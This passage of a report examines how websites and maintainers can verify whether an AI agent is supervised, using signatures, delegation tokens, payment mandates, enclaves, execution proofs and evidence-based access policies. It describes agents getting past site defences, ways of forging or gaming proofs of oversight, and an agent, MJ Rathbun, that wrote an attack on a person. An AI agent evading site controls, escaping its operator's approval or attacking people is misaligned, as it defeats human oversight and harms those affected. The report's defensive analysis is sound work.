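In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) used real scripts, some of which ran on the same browser tools as the agents. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers labeled 600 test visits from 40 features of browser and page activity, with an average accuracy of 95.8%.

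All the errors were between scripts and agents. One classifier, for example, labelled 47 of the 360 script visits as agents. All four classifiers recognised every human visit, but there were only 24 of these, from four people. Even if the visits were independent, 24 without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, which would be high enough to draw complaints if a shop challenged customers it mistook for bots.

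Xu and Li also tried asking visitors to prove that they were using a language model by answering reading-comprehension questions about long, randomly generated reports. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part at that moment, but Xu and Li point out that a visitor could use a model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards.

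Network and browser signals can also distinguish agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to specially built sites with various defences. They could tell all six from people and from one another by combining technical details of the connection and the browser. "Stealth" settings often made agents easier to detect. However, the human visits came from only two of the researchers' own machines, so the study doesn't show how often the method would mistake members of the public, whose devices vary much more, for agents.

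Sites could not always keep out the agents they detected. OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence Fayolle and colleagues tested.

Some methods go further and identify the particular agent or model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a classifier that uses an agent's actions on a page to identify the model driving it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that an observer who could not read the content of an agent's traffic could identify the type of activity with 94.1% accuracy and the agent, out of 50 known ones, with 86.7% accuracy.

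### Why detecting an agent doesn't reveal supervision

A booking site can't tell from an order whether a person was involved, even if it recognises the visitor as an agent. If one copy of a shopping agent asks its owner before buying and another doesn't, the site receives the same click from both.

The site might notice a pause while the first copy waits for its owner, but a slow model or a busy server could also cause one. A quick approval may not stand out, because the agents that Xu and Li recorded typically left 3.2 seconds between requests, and the repository agent's operator once approved a 400-line change in four seconds. An owner who watches the whole session and never needs to step in causes no pause.

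None of these studies appears to have compared supervised with unsupervised sessions of the same agent. Such a comparison might show a difference when a person takes over the browser, because human mouse movements would appear among the automated ones. Those movements would be evidence that someone was present at that moment, but a person who only reads and approves would leave none.

Even a perfect detector would only confirm to the maintainers that the repository agent is an agent, which they already know. If an agent voluntarily signs its requests, the signature can show who sent them, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved them. That information is in the records of the operator and his software providers, so the maintainers need the operator to send evidence they can check.

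## Proving identity, delegation and code

The maintainers want evidence from the operator that they can check without trusting him, and digital signatures can supply some of it. A digital signature is a value calculated from a message and a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature for that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

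What a signature proves depends on the message and on who can use the key. Different proofs answer different questions about an agent:

| Question | Proof | Whom the maintainers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | A signed web request | Whoever controls the web address that publishes the key |
| Who authorised it, and for what? | A delegation token | The service that issued the token |
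| Did a person approve this action? | A signed approval of that action | The person, and the device that holds the key |
| Which code ran? | A report from protected hardware, or a notarised record of the exchange with a remote model | The chip maker, or the notary and the remote service |

### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a way for an agent's provider to identify the agent to websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing it. The draft specification by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, has four main steps:

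1. The provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs part of each request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the site can log, limit or block the address, much as it would an IP address.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. In their definition, the "user" behind a request may be a person or another system. A request started by a timer therefore gets the same kind of signature as one a person has just typed.

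The address may not identify the party the maintainers want to know about. If the operator uses a platform that signs for all its customers, the key identifies the platform. If he publishes his own key, it identifies him only as the holder of an address, which he may have registered recently and can replace. Even so, a lasting address lets a site recognise an agent it has dealt with before, which is the protocol's main purpose.

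A signature can also cover only part of a request. Meunier and Major explain in their August draft that a signature covering only the site's name works for any page or action on that site until it expires, preferably within 24 hours. A signature covers the content of a request only if the signer adds a digest of that content. Someone could copy a signature that covers only the site's name from a harmless request for a list of issues and attach it to a request to merge. For merges, the maintainers should require a signature that covers the action and its content.

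The working group adopted the specification as a draft on 1 September 2026, so it is not yet a standard. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page had set April 2026 for submitting the technical specifications for approval. The charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent. It also excludes programming interfaces, which software uses instead of web pages. A coding agent would probably merge code through such an interface, so the finished standard may not apply to the merge request, which matters most here. Developers have published implementations in five programming languages, according to slides for an IETF meeting.

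### Tokens that name the person and the agent

An authorisation token is a signed file that an agent presents with its requests. Its entries, called claims, set out who may do what and until when. In a proposal to the IETF, Sharif points out that the "sub" claim in OpenID Connect, a common login standard, identifies the user but not the agent acting for him. If the operator ran three agents under one account, the project's site couldn't identify which agent had merged a change.

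Several proposals add a claim for the agent. The documentation of KavachOS, a software package for authorising agents, takes its claim names from two IETF drafts and includes "on_behalf_of" and "agent_id". The repository agent's token might contain the following:

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| on_behalf_of | The operator's account |
| agent_id | The repository agent |
| Permitted action | Merge pull requests |
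| Limits | Documentation files only, with at most 50 changed lines per merge |
| Expiry | 24 hours after issue |

With this token, the site would reject any merge that touched the code, whatever the model had decided to do.

Agents may also need to pass some of their authority to other agents. An individual draft at the IETF proposes "attenuating" tokens, which list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. Anyone who holds such a token can derive a narrower one from it but never a wider one. If *S*₀ is the set of actions that the original token permits, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets for the tokens derived from it in turn, then

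*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂.

The repository agent could give a subagent a token that covers only the installation guide. To check the token, the site would need the original issuer's key but no prior knowledge of the subagent.

A token lets the maintainers verify what the agent may do on their site, which is part of its granted autonomy. But they can't tell from the token whether the operator's approval step is on, because that step happens on his own computer before the request is sent. An IETF draft (2026) requires agents' credentials to be short-lived, but this doesn't help much because a script can renew a token every day without the operator deciding anything.

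A token also doesn't show that the agent was the one using it. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues observe in *VET Your Agent* (2025) that whoever controls an agent's computer can forge actions in its name, even with delegated credentials. That is a serious problem for investors who have been promised an AI's own decisions. It matters less to the maintainers, because if the operator used the agent's token to merge a change by hand, at least a person was involved.

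### Approvals with the person present or absent

Payment systems offer a detailed model for recording whether a person approved a particular action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. Either type can be open, which sets limits, or closed, which authorises a single finalised purchase.

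AP2's *Flow Examples* separate purchases by whether the person is present:

| | Person present | Person not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the person authorises | The finished purchase | Limits on later purchases, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment |
| When | After the agent has assembled the order | Before the agent finds something to buy |
| Closed mandates | The person approves them on a "Trusted Surface" | The agent signs them with its own key |

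A Trusted Surface presumably has to be an interface the agent can't operate, or the agent could approve its own purchases. In the protocol's first version, as PayPal describes it, the merchant signed the shopping cart to guarantee the order and the user signed to approve it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) now requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signed terms. The user's signature therefore covers the merchant's, and nobody can later claim that the user approved a different price.

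The agent's signature on a closed mandate is a direct record that it completed a purchase without the user. Suppose a user signs an open payment mandate for $500 and the agent makes 20 purchases of $25. The mandates would show one set of limits from the user and 20 purchases completed by the agent, and anyone holding them could count these without seeing the agent's logs. But AP2's glossary also allows those checking mandates to trust the agent's provider to construct them directly. A merchant that did so would rely on the provider to say whether the user had approved.

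The AP2 specification is still developing. According to its website, standardisation will continue in working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's mandates cover only purchases, but another draft at the IETF has agents submit other kinds of proposed operations for authorisation.

The same distinction would work for merges. The operator could sign limits beforehand, such as "documentation only", or approve one finished change at a time. To approve a finished change, he could sign the hash that version-control software already calculates for each version of a project. If the agent then revised the change, the hash would no longer match and the site could reject the old approval. This would meet the maintainers' requirement that someone approve the final version and leave a record they could check themselves.

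### Fields for an autonomy level

Relying parties would have a simpler job if an agent's credentials included its autonomy level. The closest thing in the Web Bot Auth work is an optional "trigger" field. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes this field for a file that describes an agent to websites. Its value can be "fetcher", for requests that a user initiates, or "crawler", for autonomous scanning.

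The agent's provider fills in the field, and the draft defines no check on whether the answer is true. Neither value suits the repository agent, which starts on a timer but does much more than scan. Its operator could choose "fetcher" on the same reasoning that led him to tick "operator-directed". (The file also has a field for contact details, which would have been useful to Scott Shambaugh if MJ Rathbun's operator had filled one in.)

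The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another, uses "agent cards" to describe them. The main fields in Capiscio's guide to these cards include an agent's name, skills, provider and authentication, but none is for autonomy. JamJet, a framework for building agents, has its own version of the card with an added "autonomy" field, which the developer presumably fills in.

A "passport" format from APAI has a more useful field listing the actions for which the agent will request approval. In the published example, these include deleting files and making network requests, but the agent requests approval for them only "in default mode". A relying party would still have to find out whether the operator had left the agent in that mode. The example also contains the entry "verified: false".

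A signature on a self-declared autonomy level proves only who declared it. The ACPM draft at the IETF (2026), which defines a profile of an agent's capabilities, therefore treats its trust and attestation fields as advisory unless the reader verifies them independently. Signing still has some value for enforcement, because an operator can't easily deny making a false declaration that they signed.

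There are alternatives to self-declaration. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a passport calculated entirely from logs of an agent's work. It would record how often the agent succeeded, but an agent can have a high success rate with or without supervision. An IETF draft would put human oversight requirements into authorisation tokens. A site could then see from a token that a merge needs approval, but it would still need evidence that the approval took place. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would be a better source for an autonomy field, since an outside examiner would determine the level.

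None of these formats has become a common standard for autonomy. *Agent Credentials*, a working document from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, still lists how to classify agent credentials as a topic for discussion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes agent identity standards among the gaps that standards bodies need to fill.

### Running the agent in protected hardware

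The operator could show the maintainers one configuration file and run the agent with another. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can rule this out. It is a protected part of a computer where a program runs and the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs a report containing that hash. Anyone relying on the report can then compile the published source code and compare the hash of the compiled program with the one in the report.

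If the hash covers the configuration as well as the code, the report can show whether automatic approval is on, which is stronger evidence of granted autonomy than a copy of the configuration file. But the relying party has to trust the chip maker and the enclave's design, and Grigor and colleagues warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. Someone also has to read the published code, because a program with a hidden way around approval still has a valid hash.

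An enclave can also give an agent sole control of an account. The program inside generates a new password and never reveals it, so the operator can no longer log in and post under the agent's name. The account's provider could still reset the password, and the operator could switch off the computer. The PET Rock prototype demonstrated an enclave-backed agent, though Grigor and colleagues consider it limited in scope and note that trust in it depends on a single mechanism.

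This kind of sealing is most useful against claims that overstate autonomy. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and people had similar doubts about the posts on Moltbook. The maintainers have the opposite worry and want to know that a person can and does step in, so an agent that its operator can't control would do little to reassure them.

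### Verifiable execution traces

An enclave on the operator's computer can't verify a model that runs on another company's servers, as the repository agent's does. Grigor and colleagues try to cover the whole agent with verifiable execution traces (VET). An "Agent Identity Document" lists the agent's model and tools, and how to check the output of each. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so replacing the model or a tool changes the identifier. Each step the agent takes comes with a proof, and a verifier checks the proofs and whether the steps fit together.

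The combined proof is only as strong as its weakest part. If Adv(*x*) is the set of attackers that the proof for component *x* can withstand, then

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

An attacker who can forge the record of what the repository agent read in an issue can therefore deceive the verifier, even if the proof of the model's reply is valid.

Grigor and colleagues compare several kinds of proof. These are the ones most relevant to agents:

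| Proof | What it covers | What the verifier must trust | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local enclave | A program on the operator's own hardware | Chip maker and enclave | 1–1.3 times |
| Enclave as a relay | Messages to and from a remote service | Chip maker, enclave and remote service | About the same |
| Web Proof | Messages to and from a remote service | Notary and remote service | 2–5 times |
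| Cryptographic proof of the computation | A small program or model | The cryptography | 100–10,000 times |

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust but are far too slow for large models. A proof for a neural network with 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds, while a Web Proof of a reply from a model with 8 billion parameters took about three seconds.

A Web Proof uses the encrypted connection that secure websites already offer. The operator's software and an independent notary set up the connection together, and neither can complete it alone. Only the operator's software can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The operator can then show some parts to the maintainers and keep others hidden, such as the secret key for his model account. He can't forge an exchange without the notary's signing key or the notary's help.

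In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a reply took 1.8 seconds without a proof, 2.0 through an enclave relay and 2.5 with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message, the Web Proof version took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Grigor and colleagues say the total time is typically less than three times that of a direct request. That fits this model's average of about 2.4 times over a 32-message session. But at the 32nd message, four of the five models tested took more than three times as long as a direct request, and the fastest model took nearly eight times as long.

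The repository agent could tolerate a few extra seconds per reply, since it runs only every four hours. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The study tested 500-byte messages with 1-kilobyte replies, and the researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session. A coding agent that sends several source files along with its conversation could easily exceed that limit. Larger connections are possible, but they take longer to set up, and the study didn't test them on coding work.

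Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent called VeriTrade, which combines two of these methods. It uses an enclave relay for market data, which is public, and Web Proofs for its requests to the model, because those contain secrets. Each decision takes 5.8 seconds with Web Proofs, compared with 4.2 with a relay. Together, the two methods let anyone check that a trade came from the declared model and tools.

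### What a valid proof leaves open

By "autonomy" Grigor and colleagues mean independence from the host, the party that controls the agent's computer, and they say VET does not fully achieve it. The host can still delay or withhold an output, or present an old proof as if it were new. He can also run the agent repeatedly and publish only the result he likes. Suppose the repository agent would recommend merging a doubtful change in 20% of runs. An operator who ran it ten times would get at least one recommendation with probability

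1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

and its proof would be perfectly valid.

The operator can also use the agent's inputs to dictate its output. If he tells a sealed agent to publish a paragraph word for word, the enclave will still show that the declared program ran, and the Web Proof will still show that the declared model produced the paragraph. Fixing the standing instructions in the identity document would stop him from changing them. But the agent also reads issues, and he could put the text he wants in an issue opened under another name.

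The same problem would have arisen with MJ Rathbun. A proof of execution could have shown that a model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, but not that nobody had asked for it. To prove that, the operator would have had to disclose everything the model received, and someone would still have had to trace each instruction to its source. Web Proofs let an operator hide parts of the exchange, which protects secrets but could also hide the fact that the operator dictated the text.

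Signed approvals have a similar limit, because a signature doesn't show that the signer read the request. A hardware key that needs a touch for every signature makes it harder for a script or the agent itself to sign on the operator's behalf, but it doesn't stop a person from touching it out of habit.

### One merge through the chain

Suppose the repository agent has a token to merge documentation and uses all these proofs. During its midnight run, the agent finds an outdated command in the installation guide, corrects it and opens a pull request at 00:14. At 07:40 the operator signs the hash of the final version, and the agent asks the site to merge it.

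| Link | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software signs the merge request, including its content | Someone with the key from the operator's web address signed this request | Who that person is, and whether the agent or the operator sent it |
| The token names the operator and the agent | The operator's account authorised the agent to merge documentation | Whether he approved this change |
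| The enclave reports the hash of the code and settings | The published software ran, with the approval setting the maintainers can read | What the software received as input |
| A Web Proof covers the model's reply | The declared model produced the correction in response to the disclosed input | Whether hidden input dictated it, and how many attempts came before it |
| The operator signs the final version | Someone with his key approved exactly this change | Whether he read it |

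With automatic approval, the last link would change: the agent would sign the final version with its own key, under limits the operator had signed earlier. The maintainers could see the difference on each merge without access to his settings, so they would no longer have to notice when he switched approval off.

The token and the signed approval therefore bear most directly on "operator-directed". They are also easy to require, since the site can refuse any merge that lacks either one. The enclave and the Web Proof take more effort and mostly help establish whether the declared software did the work. They would matter more if the project had promised its users that no person had written the documentation.

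A missing approval is weaker evidence than a valid one, because the operator might have read the change and forgotten to sign it. Requiring the operator's signature before every merge would remove this ambiguity, but corrections the agent made overnight would then have to wait until the operator was awake.

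## Setting access from the evidence

The maintainers now have to decide whether the repository agent may merge its own changes. They can't be certain that a person reads each one, so they have to estimate the chance that nobody does and decide whether they can accept it. In the invented figures that follow, an agent is supervised if its operator reads and approves the final version of every change, and unsupervised otherwise.

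### What the tick and the log are worth

Suppose 1,000 operators apply for merge rights, and 300 of their agents are unsupervised. Operators tick "operator-directed" for 90% of the supervised agents and 60% of the unsupervised ones. The maintainers also ask for approval logs, and find them for 80% of the supervised agents and 10% of the unsupervised ones. The operators of the unsupervised agents with logs may have clicked "approve" without reading.

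| Applicants | Supervised | Unsupervised | Chance that an agent in this group is unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Ticked the box | 630 | 180 | 22% |
| Ticked the box and have a log | 504 | 18 | 3.4% |
| Ticked the box but have no log | 126 | 162 | 56% |
| Did not tick the box | 70 | 120 | 63% |

The tick lowers the chance that an agent is unsupervised only from 30% to about 22%, because most operators who don't supervise their agents tick the box anyway. The log lowers it to about 3.4%. The same result follows from multiplying the odds:

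(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.6 / 0.9) × (0.1 / 0.8) = 1/28

Odds of 1 to 28 are a chance of 1 in 29, or 3.4%. The first fraction is the odds before the maintainers see any evidence. The other two are two-thirds for the tick and one-eighth for the log. Each is the rate at which unsupervised agents come with that evidence, divided by the rate for supervised agents. A fraction of 1 would mean that the evidence was worthless.

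Whether 3.4% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose access for one agent is worth 5 to the project over a year, and giving it to an unsupervised agent costs 100 on average. Most such agents might do no damage, but a few could pass a serious fault to everyone who installs the software. If *p* is the chance that an agent is unsupervised, access is worth granting when

5 > 100*p*,

or when *p* is below 5%. With the tick alone, the expected cost is about 22, more than four times the benefit. With the log as well, it is about 3.4, so the maintainers should grant access.

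### How easily the answer changes

If half of the applicants were unsupervised instead of 30%, there would still be a 7.7% chance that an applicant with both the tick and the log was unsupervised, and the maintainers should refuse. The tick and the log together are enough only if fewer than about 39% of applicants are unsupervised, and the tick alone is enough only if fewer than about 7% are.

Operators may also change their answers once they learn that ticking the box helps them. If every operator of an unsupervised agent ticks it, a tick slightly raises the chance that the agent is unsupervised, from 30% to 32%, because a few operators who do supervise their agents leave the box blank. Adding the log then lowers the chance only to 5.6%.

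Forgery weakens the evidence more. In the table, 162 operators ticked the box without supervising their agents and have no log. If only nine of them forge one, the chance that an agent with a tick and a log is unsupervised rises above 5%, and if half of them do, it rises to 16%. Approvals recorded by the project's own site are therefore stronger evidence than a file the operator sends, even if the entries are identical.

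The calculation also assumes that, within each group, operators with a log are no more likely than the others to tick the box. That is doubtful, because the same person supplies both. If everyone with a log also ticks the box, the tick adds nothing to the log, and the maintainers would admit 560 supervised agents and 30 unsupervised ones. The chance that an admitted agent is unsupervised would then be 5.1%, just over the limit.

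Counting the agent's own reply as a third piece of evidence could be a worse mistake, because the reply may only repeat what the operator wrote in the prompt. In that case the maintainers have learned nothing from it, and the chance is still 3.4%. Multiplying by two-thirds again, which gives 2.3%, assumes that the reply is new evidence and that agents claim supervision at the same rates as their operators tick the box.

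Several of these changes reverse the decision, because 3.4% is close to 5%. The maintainers would be guessing at all the rates, so they should grant full access only when the result is well below the limit. They could improve their guesses by checking a random sample of applicants thoroughly.

### Four ways to set access

The maintainers could grant access by declared level, grant it by verified level, limit every agent's actions whatever its level, or adjust each agent's authority as evidence about it changes. The table applies these policies to the same 1,000 applicants. It assumes that permission to merge documentation is worth 1 per agent, and that giving it to an unsupervised agent causes an average loss of 1, since maintainers can usually undo a bad edit.

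| Policy | Agents admitted | Unsupervised agents among them | Supervised agents refused | Net value over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared level | 810 | 180 | 70 | −13,950 |
| Verified level | 522 | 18 | 196 | 810, less the cost of checking |
| Enforced limits | 1,000, for documentation only | 300 | 0 | 700, less the cost of setting the limits |
| Continuous adjustment | 522 at first | 18 at first | 196 at first | Depends on how soon the maintainers notice changes |

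Setting access by declared level takes almost no resources to run, but it rewards false answers and penalises operators who admit that nobody supervises their agents. It makes sense only for moderate stakes, because the tick changes the decision only when the loss from unsupervised access is between about 8 and 22. Below that range, the maintainers could admit everyone, and above it, the tick would not be enough to admit anyone.

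**Verified level.** Requiring the log turns the loss into a gain of 810. But the maintainers have to check all 810 operators who ticked the box, so the gain disappears if each check subtracts 1, a fifth of what access is worth. For a volunteer project, spending an afternoon on each applicant could easily subtract more than that.

This policy also excludes honest people who keep poor records. Suppose companies run two-thirds of the supervised agents and hobbyists run the rest, and 95% of the companies but only half of the hobbyists have a log. Overall, 80% still have a log, but the check turns away half of the honest hobbyists and only 5% of the honest companies. A project can reduce this unfairness by letting operators approve changes on its own site, which creates the log for them. A new applicant could build up a month of approvals before asking for merge rights.

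A verified level can also go out of date. If 17 of the 504 supervised operators stop reading halfway through the year, each adds half a year of unsupervised access at a cost of 50, for a total of 850, which is more than the policy's whole gain. This risk is realistic, since the repository agent's operator switched on automatic approval after two weeks.

If the maintainers limit every agent to documentation, they don't need to know who supervises each one. Reavis argues that a policy restricting an agent to certain systems is meaningless if nothing stops the agent from reaching others. The maintainers are well placed to enforce such limits on their own site. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains why they can do little else. Its framework separates agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners share agreed rules, and agents that meet in open environments with no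 central authority. A company can change the settings of its own agents, but the maintainers can only control what outside agents do on their site.

Limits can fail if they allow more than the maintainers realise. For example, a limit to documentation still covers installation guides, where a wrong command could damage readers' computers. Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn in *Back to the Future* that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software flaw or find leftover credentials. Limits also remove most of the benefit, because the maintainers still have to merge every code change themselves.

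Limits work better when combined with verification. If the 522 verified agents may merge code and the other 478 may merge only documentation, the net value rises to 1,006, and no honest operator is shut out completely. Zheng and colleagues use a similar procedure inside a company. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable at one autonomy level, they try a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the application.

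**Continuous adjustment.** Shajari proposed in November 2026 that an agent's authority should shrink or recover as the evidence for it changes. The person who authorises the agent sets a ceiling that its authority can never exceed. Below that ceiling, a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence must be sound, and it must concern the agent as it is now. A test report on the repository agent from June may be perfectly genuine, but it no longer applies if the operator has since replaced the model.

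The system gives each change of authority a new number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. If new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit before the order goes out, the epoch becomes 42 and the system rejects the old permission. If the maintainers restricted the repository agent's access at 00:20, the same check would stop a merge that the agent had queued at midnight.

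This policy addresses operators who stop supervising. If the maintainers notice each lapse within a month, their loss is about 8 instead of 50. But they need new evidence regularly, which takes time to review and is hardest for small operators to provide. They will also suspend some well-supervised agents because of false alarms.

Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading, and acknowledges that writing a requirement into it does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce that requirement. A requirement that operators read what they approve is one example. The system could withdraw the agent's access when a signed approval is missing, but it would accept an approval that the operator signed without reading what it covered.

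### Assurance levels in the Agent Reliability Profile

The maintainers have so far treated evidence as either declared or verified. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues add a step between the two in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft dated September 2026. The draft describes a standard record for agents that banks and other financial institutions deploy. Hsu is a former acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

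A profile claims that an agent works reliably within a stated boundary, which Hsu and colleagues write as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

For a deployment *D*, *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* describes the operating conditions, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, and *C* is the set of controls. The full profile adds the evidence, minimum standards, an expiry date, the events that would void the claim, and signatures. An agent that fails a minimum safety standard gets no profile, however well it performs on average.

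The boundary stays the same at all three levels of assurance, but the evidence for it becomes more independent:

| Level | How the evidence arises | Equivalent for the repository agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The institution compiles it from its own records | The operator fills in a detailed form and attaches his settings |
| 2, Validated | Tests run on the deployed agent in its own environment | The operator runs standard tests and sends the results |
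| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | An outside examiner tests the agent and signs the report |

Level 2 improves on Level 1 because tests can reveal mistakes the operator didn't know about. But operators who run the tests themselves can still withhold or alter the results, so the maintainers would have to treat a Level 2 profile as partly declared. At Level 3, the maintainers have to trust only the assessor.

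The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time of action. Hsu and colleagues define each tier partly by what happens when the agent can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, software blocks any action outside the agent's limits and brings the agent to a safe state.

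Under its original settings, the repository agent would be close to T2. With automatic approval and no enforced limits, it doesn't meet the conditions for T4, and it reaches T3 only if it reliably asks for help. Unlike the operator's tick, a profile would therefore show that he has removed the approvals without adding the controls that should replace them.

Hsu and colleagues also specify what would disprove a claimed autonomy tier, such as approval logs that show "reflexive acceptance". The operator's four-second approval of a 400-line change would count against him under this test, even though his log shows that he approved it.

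Full profiles would be a heavy burden for a hobbyist, but the draft's idea of platform profiles might help. A platform on which people build agents can have its own profile, which guarantees an upper limit on what any agent there can do. Each agent's profile can then rely on the platform's controls, and software can generate most of a Level 1 profile. But if one agent breaks through the platform's limit, every profile that relies on that limit becomes void.

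### A decision about the repository agent

The repository agent's operator ticked the box but has not yet produced an approval log. On the invented rates, the chance that his agent is unsupervised is 56%, far above the 5% limit. The maintainers should therefore refuse unrestricted merge rights. They can still offer him something useful:

- The agent may merge small documentation changes without approval, except to files that contain commands for readers to run.
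- It may merge code only after the operator has signed the final version, and the project's site blocks any other attempt.
- Only a maintainer may publish a release.
- All these permissions expire after 90 days unless he renews them.

If the operator already reads every change, signing the code changes will add little work. If he doesn't, he can start reading them or settle for documentation. The maintainers should also plant an occasional fault, with his consent, since he could sign changes without reading them.

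The access decision should specify what triggers reclassification of the agent, because any of the facts behind the decision may change. Hsu and colleagues list model updates, new tools, wider credentials and weaker controls as changes that can void or narrow a profile. Shajari adds changes to the agent's memory and learned skills, and changes in its surroundings that leave the agent unchanged.

| Trigger | Response |
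|---|---|
| The operator changes the model, tools or standing instructions | Suspend code merges until the agent passes its tests again |
| The agent gains new credentials | Suspend all merges until the maintainers know it can't use the operator's account |
| The operator misses a planted fault or approves long changes within seconds | A maintainer reviews every code change before it goes in |
| Strangers post hostile instructions in the project's issues | Suspend all merges until a maintainer has dealt with them |
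| The operator transfers the agent to someone else | End all permissions and require a new application |
| Ninety days pass | Ask for a new declaration and a month of records |
| A year passes without a serious problem | Consider wider permissions |

Some changes should not end the operator's access. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a profile, changes that require only a partial retest, and changes that don't affect the claim. Moving the log files to another folder would not affect the claim. If the maintainers suspended the agent for changes like that, the operator would soon stop reporting them.

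Reporting is a weak point because the first two triggers occur on the operator's computer. The maintainers can withdraw access if the operator fails to report, but they would usually learn of the failure only after something else had gone wrong. The limits on the site should come first because they don't depend on the operator's reports.

### Who must prove the level

The operator should have to prove the agent's level when he asks for access. He holds most of the evidence and gains from a favourable decision, whereas the maintainers would suffer the consequences of a mistake. They can refuse merge rights without proving that his self-report is false, because refusal isn't a punishment. A prosecutor must prove that a declaration was false, as in the case against Nate's founder, because a conviction takes away someone's money or liberty.

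This burden is fair only if the maintainers say in advance what evidence would satisfy them and keep the evidence they require in proportion to the permission. Requiring an independent audit before a hobbyist's agent can correct spelling would amount to a ban. Reavis proposes a similar system for companies, in which anyone who wants more autonomy for an agent has to persuade people at a more senior level.

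The operator should also remain responsible for proof after he gets access. If a trigger reduces the agent's permissions, he has to show that the problem is resolved before the agent gets them back. The maintainers should explain the reduction to him and give him a way to respond, because their checks can be wrong.

### What official frameworks require

By December 2026, official texts referred to levels of autonomy more often than they defined them. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This wording covers both barely and highly autonomous systems, but the Act provides no scale for telling them apart.

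Article 14 of the Act comes closer to tying a duty to an autonomy level. It requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Once these duties take effect, the provider must be able to show the authorities that it complies. But whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, so the repository agent would probably fall outside this rule. Reavis also expects that numbered autonomy levels might not match the Act's categories neatly.

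Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital minister announced it in Davos on 22 January. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues:

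| Degree of involvement | When the agent needs approval |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | At every step |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database |
| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit its actions afterwards |

With automatic approval, the repository agent fits the observer level in Singapore's version of the scale. It fell between two levels on the original scale, which limits the observer to logs and an off-switch. In Singapore's version, the observer can also be an operator who never approves anything but can still change the agent's instructions.

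IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of that oversight because people tend to trust a capable system too readily. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 20 May update to its framework added practices and case studies on this tendency, multi-agent systems and third-party agents. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

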